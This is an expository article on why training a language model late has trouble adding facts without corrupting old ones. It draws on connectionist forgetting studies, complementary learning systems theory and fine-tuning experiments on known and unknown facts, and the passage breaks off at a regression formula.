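# Why late-stage training struggles to add knowledge without corrupting it

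## How language models are trained and where facts are stored

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training runs text through the network and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Some predictions depend on facts, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is", so the network learns facts as it learns to predict text. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state or use from its weights alone, without the prompt supplying the information.

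Most of that knowledge enters during the first and longest stage of training. Developers often want to add more later because the world changes after they collect the training text and some of that text was false. Adding knowledge late is difficult because a model may need many repetitions to learn a new fact, fail to use it when a question is worded differently from the training text, or lose facts it had before. Researchers have studied this problem for more than three decades, first in small simulated networks and now in current language models.

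### How training changes the weights

Every stage of training relies on gradient descent. The network makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction missed. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Training then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

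θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Nothing in this procedure confines a step to one fact. If A and B are two training examples, a small step on A changes the loss on B by roughly

ΔL_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The product in brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A positive sum means that learning A also helps with B, and a negative sum means that it harms B. In a long training run over mixed text, B or something like it soon appears again and its gradient repairs the harm, but training on A alone provides no such correction.

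### The stages of training and their sizes

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large, mixed body of text. The company Reflection pretrained Beam, a model with publicly available weights, on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). About 40 per cent of those tokens came from web pages, 35 per cent from code and 24 per cent from scientific and technical material. The collection held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, so training went through each source 1.73 times on average.

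Midtraining usually follows pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as an intermediate phase between pretraining and the later work that turns a model into an assistant. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from less text, which the developers choose more carefully. Beam was trained on 850 billion tokens of this text, mostly code and science, and then on another 100 billion to extend the length of text it could handle. Continued pretraining is a broader term for further next-token training, such as when an outside group trains a finished model on medical papers.

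In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example questions with answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The version that reasons at length before answering was then fine-tuned on about 45 billion tokens, and the smaller direct-answer version on 3.4 billion, or about one token for every 1,700 of pretraining. Proportions like these give some appeal to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining.

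Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training. The model writes its own attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scale can be very large, as with Beam, which produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks. But in this stage the model learns from scores on its own output, not from documents that state facts.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists the data and learning rate for each main training stage of a smaller model with open weights, training data and code.

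| Stage | Material | Amount | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mixed web text, mathematics, code | 7.1 trillion tokens | 0.0004 |
| Midtraining | Selected science, code and reasoning text | about 100 billion tokens | 0.0002 |
| Long-context training, part 1 | Long documents | about 194 billion tokens | 0.0002 |
| Long-context training, part 2 | Mathematics, code and reasoning | about 20 billion tokens | 0.0001 |
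| Supervised fine-tuning | Questions with worked answers | about 2.9 million examples | 0.0001 |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 150,000 pairs | 0.00000008 |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with checkable instructions | 29,800 prompts | 0.000001 |

Pretraining ended at a learning rate of 0.00004 and supervised fine-tuning began at more than twice that, so the rate does not fall steadily from one row to the next. Late-stage training, meaning any change to the weights after the bulk of pretraining, thus covers a wide range of conditions, but the underlying procedure is the same throughout. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning encodes new information just as pretraining does and differs from it in the scale of the data.

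### A picture of factual recall

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The network represents the token at each position as a long list of numbers, and each layer updates those numbers by adding to them. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP), which processes each position separately.

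*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". On the common account, early attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last token, so that the representation there stands for the person. Feed-forward layers then add facts associated with her. Information about the question passes from the words "mother tongue" to the end of the prompt, where attention retrieves "German" from the enriched representation of the name. Much of this account comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which intervened on the attention links between chosen positions to find where information reached the answer. It also found that the attention heads that extract the answer often store some subject-to-fact associations in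 their own weights.

The feed-forward step resembles a lookup in a table. In a simple form, the layer computes

FF(x) = Σ f(p_i · x) v_i

where x is the representation of the subject, each p_i is a pattern in the layer's first set of weights, each v_i is a vector in its second set, and f suppresses weak matches. The better x fits a pattern, the more of the corresponding vector the layer adds. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, accordingly compare these layers to a key-value database. The patterns are the keys, the vectors are the values, and the representation of the name is the query that the layer matches against the keys. Unlike a database, the layer does not need an exact match. A name whose representation resembles Merkel's will match some of the same keys and bring back part of what hers does.

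A language model has far more to represent than it has neurons, the individual units inside a layer. It therefore spreads each item over many neurons and uses each neuron for many items, an arrangement known as superposition. This makes it hard to find a weight that belongs to only one fact. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes factual recall through the connections from a "Michael Jordan" feature to features for facts about him. Under superposition, those connections run through neurons that also help represent other people and subjects, so changing one of the weights also affects how the model represents them.

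### How far to trust the picture

Hochman and colleagues tested how locally two models with eight billion weights each, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3, store facts. They let the representation of "Angela Merkel" pass through only some of the layers and substituted the model's values for Bill Gates at the others. If the model still answered "German", it could do without the layers left out. Most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them. Most also had at least one alternative route through deeper layers, which could produce the answer when the usual route was unavailable. This suggests that a fact is more like a computation over several layers than an entry stored in one place.

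Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, question whether the feed-forward layer stores facts. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts and found that each subject's vector came to contain a blend of all its answers, while the feed-forward layer only selected the answer that fitted the question. When they froze that layer and set up subject vectors for an entirely new collection of facts, it still picked out the right answers, which it could not have done if it stored the old facts. These were toy networks in which each subject was a single token with its own vector, and the experiments on ordinary pretrained models are preliminary. The researchers suggest that in real models, where a name usually spans several tokens, such a blend might form in the middle layers. The network would then build it with shared weights, and it would again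 be difficult to change one fact without affecting others.

Which layers fine-tuning damages is also unsettled. Zhao and colleagues compared models before and after supervised fine-tuning and found the largest changes in the last layers. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the similarity between the two versions' representations stayed above 0.98 (on a scale where 1 means identical structure) up to layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 at the end. They infer that new information overwrites old mainly in the last layers. However, they measured weight changes only in the attention weights, and according to the lookup account, most facts are stored in the feed-forward layers.

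### Four outcomes that look alike

Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, which let them control exactly which facts a model had been trained on. One of the invented people, James Frida Zhu, comes from Shanghai. Suppose his biography appears late in a model's training.

The model may fail to learn the fact, in which case it does no better when asked for Zhu's birthplace than a model that has learned only how common each birthplace is in the data. Zucchet and colleagues calculate that level of performance and use it as their baseline for no knowledge.

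A model may also recite a fact without being able to use it, completing the training sentence correctly but failing when the wording changes. The paper distinguishes memorising the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from knowing the fact, which doesn't depend on the sentence. Its tests therefore used sentence templates that the model had not seen for the person in question. This is still a mild test, since the model only has to supply the same item in a new sentence. A harder test would require something that follows from the fact, such as which country issued Zhu's birth certificate. Integration means that a model can use a new fact to answer new questions of this kind while its older knowledge stays intact.

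A third possibility is that the model learns Zhu's birthplace but can no longer recall somebody else's. Measuring this requires retesting the model on questions it answered correctly before the training. A wrong answer does not prove that the information has left the weights, because the training may have changed only how the model retrieves it.

A model may guess about people who were not in its training data, and a confident false answer of this kind is called a hallucination. In the biography experiments, models gave overconfident answers about unseen people as soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, before any fine-tuning. Some studies use the term more narrowly, for wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Hallucination in this sense is a form of knowledge loss. A single accuracy score can hide these changes, because a model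 that gains fifty facts and loses fifty others ends with the same score.

### Stability and plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to change in response to new data, and stability is its retention of what it learned earlier. Both depend on the same weights, so increasing one tends to reduce the other. A severe loss of stability is called catastrophic interference. Complementary learning systems theory proposes that the brain avoids this by pairing a fast-learning system with a slow-learning one.

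Developers manage this tension through training settings such as the learning rate and the data mixture. Reflection tried several learning rates for Beam's midtraining and chose a peak of 5 per cent of the pretraining maximum to "balance forgetting and learning". It also mixed in old material, which made up 10 per cent of the data in the first part of midtraining and 35 per cent in the second. In trials for the second part, scores on long documents rose consistently, while other scores fell by amounts that depended on the mixture.

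Instella-MoE shows how large such a loss can be. Part 1 of its long-context training cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.1 to 62.8, although the mixture included general material meant to limit forgetting. Part 2, with about a tenth as many tokens, raised the score to 81.5 but lost some of the gains on long documents. The quick recovery could equally mean that the ability had only become hard to reach or that the model relearned it from the part 2 data, which was full of mathematics. These scores also measure skills, which may behave differently from single facts.

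### What differs when a fact arrives late

Facts that appear in pretraining usually differ from facts that appear in fine-tuning in four ways at once, so simply comparing the two stages cannot show which of the four causes a difference in the results.

*Number of exposures.* A well-known fact appears in many pretraining documents. Beam's developers removed near-copies by comparing sequences of tokens, which leaves separate articles about the same event in place. A fine-tuning set may state a fact once, and the model sees it again only if the trainer makes several passes over the set.

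Separate documents state a fact in different words and contexts, while repeated passes over one small dataset show the model the same sentences. In the biography experiments, models acquired knowledge instead of memorising only when the text varied enough.

Beam's developers shuffled their pretraining data across the whole run and split up long documents to scatter the pieces, because a document that dominated several batches in a row caused visible disturbances in training. Every batch from a narrow fine-tuning set contains the same kind of material unless the trainer mixes in other data.

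Early in pretraining, a model has little knowledge to overwrite, but it also lacks the attention patterns it needs to recall facts. Zucchet and colleagues saw their models first learn how common each answer was, then stall, and only afterwards learn facts about individuals. During the stall, the models were forming the attention patterns that connect a name to its facts. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the stall disappeared. Late in training, these patterns are already in place, but the weights also store many other facts.

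## The penguin simulations and the theory of two learning systems

In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen tested whether a small neural network forgets the way people do. They used a standard experiment on human memory, in which volunteers learn a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, until they can give the second word whenever they see the first. The volunteers then learn a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, such as locomotive–banana. At intervals the experimenter tests them on the first list to see how much they still remember.

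McCloskey and Cohen's network used one group of input units for the cue word and another for the list, so "locomotive, list one" and "locomotive, list two" were different inputs and the network could in principle have stored both answers. They trained it on the first list and then on the second list alone. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, compared the outcome with results from a 1959 experiment with people. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it when their learning of the second had levelled off. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

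McCloskey and Cohen got the same result with arithmetic. As French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of this research, they taught a network the 17 sums that add one to a single digit and then the 17 that add two. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent within five rounds of training on the twos, to 1 per cent by the tenth round, and to zero by the fifteenth. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, independently found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another. These networks were also poor at distinguishing the items they had been trained on from new ones, and further training could make that worse.

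Both studies counted an item as forgotten once the network stopped producing the right output. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and often found that a network that seemed to have lost everything recovered it after brief retraining. The early figures therefore overstate the loss in some cases, though later work found others where the loss was more severe.

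### A network that learned about living things

Word lists pair words arbitrarily, such as "locomotive" with "dishtowel", so learning one pair doesn't help with the next. Most knowledge has more structure. Someone who hears that an egret is a bird, for example, can guess that it has feathers. To study how structured knowledge is learned, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly used a network that the psychologist David Rumelhart had designed in 1990.

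The network completes simple statements. It has an input unit for each concept and one for each of the relations *isa*, *is*, *can* and *has*. When "robin" and "can" are on, it should turn on the output units "grow", "move" and "fly". The concepts include eight particular living things (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, salmon and sunfish) and, in the 1995 version, general terms such as "bird" and "plant". Signals from the concept units first reach a layer of eight representation units, whose pattern of activity is the network's internal representation of the concept. Another layer combines this pattern with the relation and sends signals to the output units.

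McClelland and colleagues started with random weights, presented all the true statements in mixed order, and adjusted the weights slightly after each one. They went through the whole set 500 times. After 25 passes the representations followed no sensible pattern, and oak was closer to canary than to pine. By 200 passes plants had separated from animals. By 500 the network had learned the full hierarchy, with the two birds most similar to each other and birds closer to fish than to any plant. The inputs didn't encode these similarities, because each concept had its own arbitrary unit. Robin and canary ended up with similar representations because the network had to give nearly the same answers for both.

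Similar representations let the network generalise. The researchers added a sparrow and taught the network only that it was a living thing, an animal and a bird, mixing these facts with the old ones. The network gave the sparrow a representation close to those of the robin and the canary. Although it had never trained on questions about what a sparrow can do or what it has, it answered them correctly wherever the answers for the robin and the canary were the same. Where those answers differed, its output was a compromise between them.

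### Two ways to teach the penguin

McClelland and colleagues next added a penguin, which the network had to classify as a bird even though it can swim and cannot fly. They taught the penguin in two ways, each time starting from the trained network and using the same learning rate. In focused learning, they presented the penguin facts alone, over and over. In interleaved learning, they added those facts to the original set and continued training on all of it.

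Focused learning was much faster than interleaved learning. Interleaving slowed learning about the penguin partly because the other facts took up most of the training, and partly because each presentation of the penguin produced less progress than under focused learning.

The researchers then tested what the network had retained, using the *can* relation for all 15 original concepts. Under focused learning, the network came to treat every animal, and to a lesser extent every plant, as something that swims and does not fly. Its performance on birds became much worse, with the errors falling on the outputs where a robin differs from a penguin. Its performance on fish improved slightly. Penguins and fish have the same abilities in this network (they can grow, move and swim), so every penguin example also trained it on salmon and sunfish.

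With interleaved learning, the network also learned the penguin eventually, with hardly any damage to what it already knew. If a penguin example shifted the network's output for the robin towards swimming, the next robin example shifted it back. Only changes that suited both birds accumulated, and these gave the penguin its own representation among those of the other animals.

McClelland and colleagues point out that focused learning did less damage here than in the word-list experiment. The word lists required a completely new answer to an old cue, whereas most of what the network had to learn about the penguin agreed with something it had already learned.

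### Why overlap both helps and harms

A single layer of weights is enough to show where the damage comes from. Let W be the weights that turn a representation x into an output Wx. Suppose training presents a new item A, and let e_A be the difference between the correct output and the actual one. With the usual squared-error loss, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η adds η e_A x_Aᵀ to the weights. The output for an old item B then changes by

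Δy_B = η (x_A · x_B) e_A

The term in brackets measures how much the two representations overlap. If they have nothing in common, it is zero, and learning A doesn't change B's output. The more they overlap, the more B's output moves in the same direction as A's. This is how learning about a sparrow can improve the network's output for other birds, but it is also how learning about a penguin shifts the output for a robin toward "swims". The formula is exact only for one step in one linear layer, because in a deeper network the representations shift too.

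Many early remedies reduced the overlap. French's method added a training step that raised the activity of the most active hidden units and lowered that of the rest, so that each item used only a few units. This cut forgetting significantly as long as the network did not have to learn too many patterns. The ALCOVE model used hidden units that each responded only to inputs close to a particular point. These narrow response ranges kept items apart, and interference rose when researchers widened them.

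Such remedies have drawbacks. French reports that networks with sparse codes, where few units are active at once, generalised less well to new examples and were worse at telling items apart. McClelland and colleagues argue more generally that a network stores what it learns about one thing in the weights of the units that represent it, so that learning can benefit another thing only if the two share some units. If no items shared units, they would not interfere with one another, but the network could not have inferred anything about the sparrow.

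McRae and Hetherington (1993) found that interference disappeared when they trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain before giving it new items one after another. French attributes this to the sample already containing the domain's regularities, so that later items look much like earlier ones and require little change to the network. Their network is the closest early parallel to a pretrained language model, but the result covers only new items that follow the old regularities, which the penguin does not.

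### A fast store and a slow learner

People can learn that penguins swim without concluding that robins do, often after hearing it only once. McClelland and colleagues looked for an explanation in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobes. Surgeons had removed large parts of it from both sides of the brain of the best-known patient, HM. Afterwards, his memory was severely impaired for new events and for those from the weeks and months before surgery, but his intellect and older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases, the memory loss extends back 15 years or more, and it is always worst for the recent past.

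The pattern was clearer in experiments on rats. Those that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while those that lost it some time afterwards did much better. The memory must become less dependent on the hippocampus in the interval, because ordinary fading would leave an older memory weaker than a recent one.

Complementary learning systems theory explains this with two kinds of learning. The hippocampus stores an experience quickly, in sparse patterns that overlap little even for similar situations. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses overlapping representations and changes its connections only slightly each time, so it can pick out what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus trains the neocortex through replay. During rest, sleep or recollection, it reactivates a stored pattern, and each reactivation trains the neocortex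 a little, interleaved with other experiences. A person who hears about penguins therefore stores the fact in the hippocampus at once, while the neocortex learns it over a long period through these interleaved replays.

McClelland and colleagues give two reasons why the neocortex has to learn slowly. The first is statistical. Take a simple rule by which a connection w comes to record how strongly two units i and j are active together:

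Δw = ε (a_i a_j − w)

Here a_i and a_j are the activities of the two units and ε is the learning rate. If ε is 1, each new experience completely replaces the w left by earlier ones. If ε is small, w becomes a running average over many experiences, which is a better estimate of what usually holds. The second reason is that in networks with several layers, the best change to one weight depends on the values of the others, so large simultaneous changes can undo each other.

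Slow transfer also affects which memories survive. Hippocampal memories decay, so a detail must reach the neocortex before its hippocampal trace is gone. Details common to many experiences transfer soonest, if the neocortex doesn't already hold them, while peculiar ones may never transfer. An arbitrary fact encountered only once can still last if the brain replays it often enough.

Some of this has direct support. In rats, hippocampal cells that fired together while the animal explored a space also fired together during later rest and sleep, but not during sleep beforehand. McClelland and colleagues conceded in 1995 that there was little direct evidence that this activity then reinstates patterns in the neocortex. *A complementary systems account of word learning* (Davis and Gaskell, 2009) reviewed brain imaging of adults learning new spoken words. The hippocampus responded differently as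 learning began, but the cortex treated the new items like real words only after a night's consolidation. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* explains why the cortex might need this protection. In that account, a network trained on a large vocabulary and then taught just one new word would overwrite other words.

The theory also implies that the neocortex should learn a little on its own, since every experience passes through it. Davis and Gaskell cite two patients with almost complete damage to the hippocampus and neighbouring areas who had shown no memory, in ordinary tests, of facts and faces from after their injury. When they could rely on a feeling of familiarity, for instance to pick a famous face from unknown ones, both showed some knowledge acquired since then, though far less than healthy people.

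### Rats that learned a new place in one session

*Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) describes a 2007 experiment by Tse and colleagues that seemed to contradict the theory. Rats searched for buried food in an arena with six possible locations. At the start of each trial, a rat tasted one flavour of food, which indicated where more of it was buried. Over several weeks, the rats gradually learned all six pairs of flavour and place.

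The researchers then replaced two of the pairs with new flavours at new locations near the old ones, and trained the rats on them in a single session. The next day the rats went to the new locations far more than to others. A day later the researchers surgically destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. After recovering, these rats still remembered both the new pairs and the old ones. The neocortex must have taken in the new pairs within 48 hours, without losing the old ones. In an unfamiliar arena even healthy rats learned at the original slow pace, so the speed depended on the layout they already knew. Tse and colleagues called this prior structure a schema.

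McClelland replied that the 1995 simulations had tested only a new item that conflicted with existing knowledge. The penguin was classified as a bird but had a fish's abilities. He returned to the Rumelhart network and trained it on a trout and a cardinal as well, one at a time and with identical settings.

| New item | Taught that it is | Taught that it can | Speed of focused learning | Damage to old knowledge |
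|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | a living thing, an animal, a fish | grow, move, swim | Fast | Slight |
| Cardinal | a living thing, an animal, a bird | grow, move, fly | Fast | Slight |
| Penguin | a living thing, an animal, a bird | grow, move, swim | Slower | Considerable |

Interleaving reduced even the slight damage from the trout and the cardinal, but it slowed their learning too.

The trout and the penguin differ in which weights have to change. Each item has its own weights from its input unit to the representation layer, and all items share the weights after that. To learn the trout, the network mostly needs to adjust the trout's own weights until they produce the representation it already has for fish. Both trout statements push those weights the same way, so the error soon vanishes. For the penguin, one statement pushes towards the birds and the other towards the fish. The two partly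 cancel, so the error persists and training keeps changing the shared weights, which robins and salmon also depend on.

McClelland checked this by freezing every weight except the new item's own. After 20 rounds of training, each of the trout's outputs was closer to the right value than to the wrong one, and results for the cardinal were similar. Not all of the penguin's outputs met that standard even after 100 rounds.

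A further simulation used scrambled items with impossible mixtures of properties, such as one that was both a plant and a fish and could sing. After five rounds, the average error on the most important outputs had fallen from 0.81 to 0.47 for the trout and the cardinal, but only from 0.86 to about 0.83 for the scrambled items. McClelland also divided the net change in the weights leading to the representation layer by the sum of all the separate changes along the way. The ratio was 0.93 in the runs with a trout or a cardinal, but 0.27 in those with scrambled items, where most of the changes to these weights cancelled out. Similarly, in a 2011 experiment by Tse and colleagues, genes associated with changes in synapses were far more active in the rats' neocortex after two new pairs in the familiar arena than after six in a strange one.

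In *Integration of new information in memory*, McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020) use "schema-consistent" narrowly, for an item that can join an existing schema without altering or extending it. The simulated trout qualifies because no features distinguish it from a salmon. It was still an arbitrary fact in one respect, because the network had no advance information about whether the new input unit stood for a fish or a bird.

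A study of people also supports this idea. In *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory*, Reverberi, Dolfen and colleagues (2026) taught 60 volunteers a sequence of eight key presses and, the next day, a version with two keys swapped. They varied where the new sequence started, so that 75 per cent of the keys kept their old positions for half the volunteers and 12.5 per cent did for the others. The volunteers with more keys in their old positions performed better. Their motor cortex also showed reduced connectivity with several regions, including the hippocampus. This is consistent with the idea that compatible material can bypass the slow route, although brain scans of this kind cannot trace where a memory goes.

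### Replaying only what is similar

If safe learning required a learner to go back over everything it knew, each addition would become more expensive as knowledge grew. The 2020 paper asks whether a smaller selection would do. It uses linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. Their knowledge fits in a table M with a row for each item and a column for each property, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into a sum of simpler ones:

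M = Σ s_k u_k v_kᵀ

In each term, u_k sorts the items into groups, v_k lists the properties that go with that grouping, and s_k is the grouping's strength. For a set of two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers, the first two terms capture the average animal and the average plant. The next two separate birds from fish and trees from flowers, and the last four distinguish individual items.

A new item usually has one part that these existing terms can express and another that needs a new term. According to McClelland and colleagues, a network can learn the first part rapidly without interleaving, but the second takes gradual, interleaved training. The network would therefore learn almost at once that a more realistic trout is a fish, but only slowly learn how it differs from a salmon.

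The same analysis indicates which old items need protection. When a new item overlaps only with those in one branch of the hierarchy, interleaving can concentrate on that branch, a method the 2020 paper calls similarity-weighted interleaved learning. The network then integrates the item faster and with less interleaving overall. This works because, under the overlap formula, learning a new item doesn't disturb old items whose representations share nothing with it. The analysis assumes a strict hierarchy, though, and the researchers note that real distinctions such as sex cut across species. In such domains, the items at risk may be scattered over several branches.

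### Objections to the theory

Some critics doubt that two systems are necessary. French's review lists several memory models, including Sparse Distributed Memory, that store items in a single system and forget gradually, at least until they reach a capacity limit, because their codes for different items overlap little. The review treats two interacting systems as one possible solution and leaves open whether the brain needs them. Replay also doesn't always require storing old examples. Robins (1995) fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs with the new material. The pairs protected the old knowledge, though less well than the original examples would have.

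A second dispute concerns whether memories leave the hippocampus. According to multiple trace theory and trace transformation theory, some memories depend on it for life. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* presents a model that can accommodate both views, because limits on transfer between brain regions leave some memories in the hippocampus. The dispute matters a good deal for the account of amnesia but less for the argument about interference, which rests on how networks with overlapping representations behave.

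The rat experiments also pose a problem for the 2013 reply. Rats without a hippocampus kept the pairs they had just learned but could not learn new ones, even in the familiar arena, whereas the simulated network learned about the trout without anything like a hippocampus. McClelland and colleagues conjecture in the 2020 paper that replay during and after the session turned a few experiences into many, but nobody knows how much replay took place. The simulation therefore gives a reason why fast learning in the neocortex can be harmless, but it doesn't explain how the rats got enough practice from one session.

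Sequential training may erase earlier learning even in animals that have both a hippocampus and a neocortex. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second delay no faster the second time, as if the first training had left no trace. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them rapidly, which favours interleaving.

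McClelland acknowledges the limits of the Rumelhart network. Its signals travel in only one direction, and its learning rule is biologically doubtful. A few presentations of the penguin are enough to start damaging existing knowledge, whereas the neocortex seems better protected from unfamiliar material. The network's design also favours the trout, because each item has its own input weights and changes to them cannot harm anything else.

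### Predictions for language models

Fine-tuning only on a small set of new facts is a form of focused learning. If language models behave like the Rumelhart network, it should mainly harm knowledge about subjects whose internal representations resemble that of the new subject. Experiments with invented place names have since tested this prediction.

The harm should also be greater the more a new fact conflicts with what a model already knows. Facts about James Frida Zhu, the invented man from Shanghai in the biography experiments, are more like the trout. His name is new, but a model already represents people, cities and the relation between them, so it only has to link the name to a familiar kind of answer. Such facts should be the quickest to learn and do the least damage. A penguin-like fact would combine properties that the model has learned to keep apart. Teaching a model that the capital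 of France is now Lyon would be most like learning the second word list, because it pairs an old cue with a new answer.

The parallel is weakest at the input, because a language model has no input unit used only for Zhu. It represents him with shared weights, so even a fact that fits its earlier training may cause more interference than the trout did.

Mixing old material into the training should reduce the damage but slow the learning, and most of the benefit should come from old material on subjects similar to the new. Developers of language models have tried several forms of this replay, and some have built artificial fast memories to serve as the hippocampus. Lowering the learning rate should be a poor substitute for either, because small steps in the same direction add up if nothing counteracts them.

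The simulations also suggest what kind of errors to expect. The network began to give the penguin's answers for the robin, rather than random ones. A model trained too hard on one new fact should likewise begin to give the new answer for related subjects, while its accuracy holds steady or improves on subjects for which that answer is correct.

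## Fine-tuning a model on facts it knew and facts it did not

In the penguin simulations, new learning did damage because it changed shared weights. In the early 2020s, language model researchers worried instead that training a model on facts it didn't know would teach it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this by sorting facts according to whether a model already knew them, then fine-tuning it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

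### The argument that fine-tuning teaches guessing

Behaviour cloning trains a model to reproduce what a human expert did. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, pointed out that the expert may know things the model does not. When the expert confidently states an answer the model lacks, the model can copy only the confidence, so it guesses and continues as if it knew the answer.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder. He pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off it. If a training example gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars, and the model already has that fact, it learns to output what it knows. Suppose another example gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, but the pretraining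 text never mentioned the film. The answer is correct, but on Schulman's account the model learns to answer without having the fact. Fine-tuning data should therefore match what the network knows, but the people who write the data usually can't tell what that is.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and described two possible results of training a model on an answer it does not know. The model might memorise that one answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful, or it might generalise from the example and learn to make things up. Since nobody knows which answers a model lacks, Goldberg concluded that supervised training cannot avoid the problem. Reinforcement learning could, because invented answers are usually wrong and would score badly.

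Readers commenting on Goldberg's post objected that pretraining also makes a model predict facts it has not met before, and nobody regards that as teaching it to deceive. If fine-tuning changes all the weights, they argued, the model might simply learn that the film is called "Solo". Another reader pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, which hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. A third replied that this result held only for the largest version.

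### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Gekhman and colleagues estimated a model's knowledge by asking it the same question many times. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized pretrained model from Google, and put four solved examples of the same kind before each question, repeating this with ten different sets of examples. For each set, they collected one answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and 16 by sampling with some randomness. They used these 170 answers to place the question in one of four categories.

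| Category | How the model answered | Example | Questions in the training pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer was right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 19,528 |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers were right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda, but sometimes the model gave Belmopan) | 20,674 |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer was right, but some sampled ones were | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist, but the greedy answers included film director and actor) | 13,825 |
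| Unknown | No answer was right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County, but the model gave Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas) | 27,673 |

The first three categories together count as Known. The sorting is approximate, because an answer had to match the reference exactly. When the researchers checked 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong and the others either paraphrased the reference or differed from it in how specific they were. Still, few known facts can have been sorted into Unknown, because no fine-tuned model later got more than 3.2 per cent of the Unknown test questions right. Unknown also covers two different situations, since a model with no information about Benedict and a model that strongly associates it with Texas would both give 170 wrong answers.

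The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the public database Wikidata, and covered 12 relations such as birthplace, spouse, capital and record label. Every training set had 6,142 questions with the same mix of relations, and only the share of Unknown questions varied. The test questions shared no subject or answer with the training questions, so training never restated or contradicted a test fact.

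The researchers avoided invented facts, such as a false birthplace for Barack Obama, because they would replace things the model knew. The study therefore mostly tests the effect of adding knowledge, which the penguin simulations suggest should do less damage than contradicting what the model knows.

### Slow to learn and harmful once learned

Each model trained for 50 epochs (passes through its training set) and by the end answered every training question correctly. Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked earlier, usually between the fifth and tenth epochs. Stopping training at that peak is called early stopping. At that point the model had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones.

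The Unknown examples had done almost no harm by early stopping. Removing them and training on only the remaining Known examples gave nearly the same accuracy at that point. By 50 epochs, models trained with Unknown examples did clearly worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Models trained only on Known examples lost very little accuracy between early stopping and 50 epochs, so extended training alone was not enough to cause the damage. Learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower gave consistent results.

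A linear regression summarised the pattern across all mixtures and epochs:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 (N_kn / |D|) − 8.3 (N_unk / |D|)

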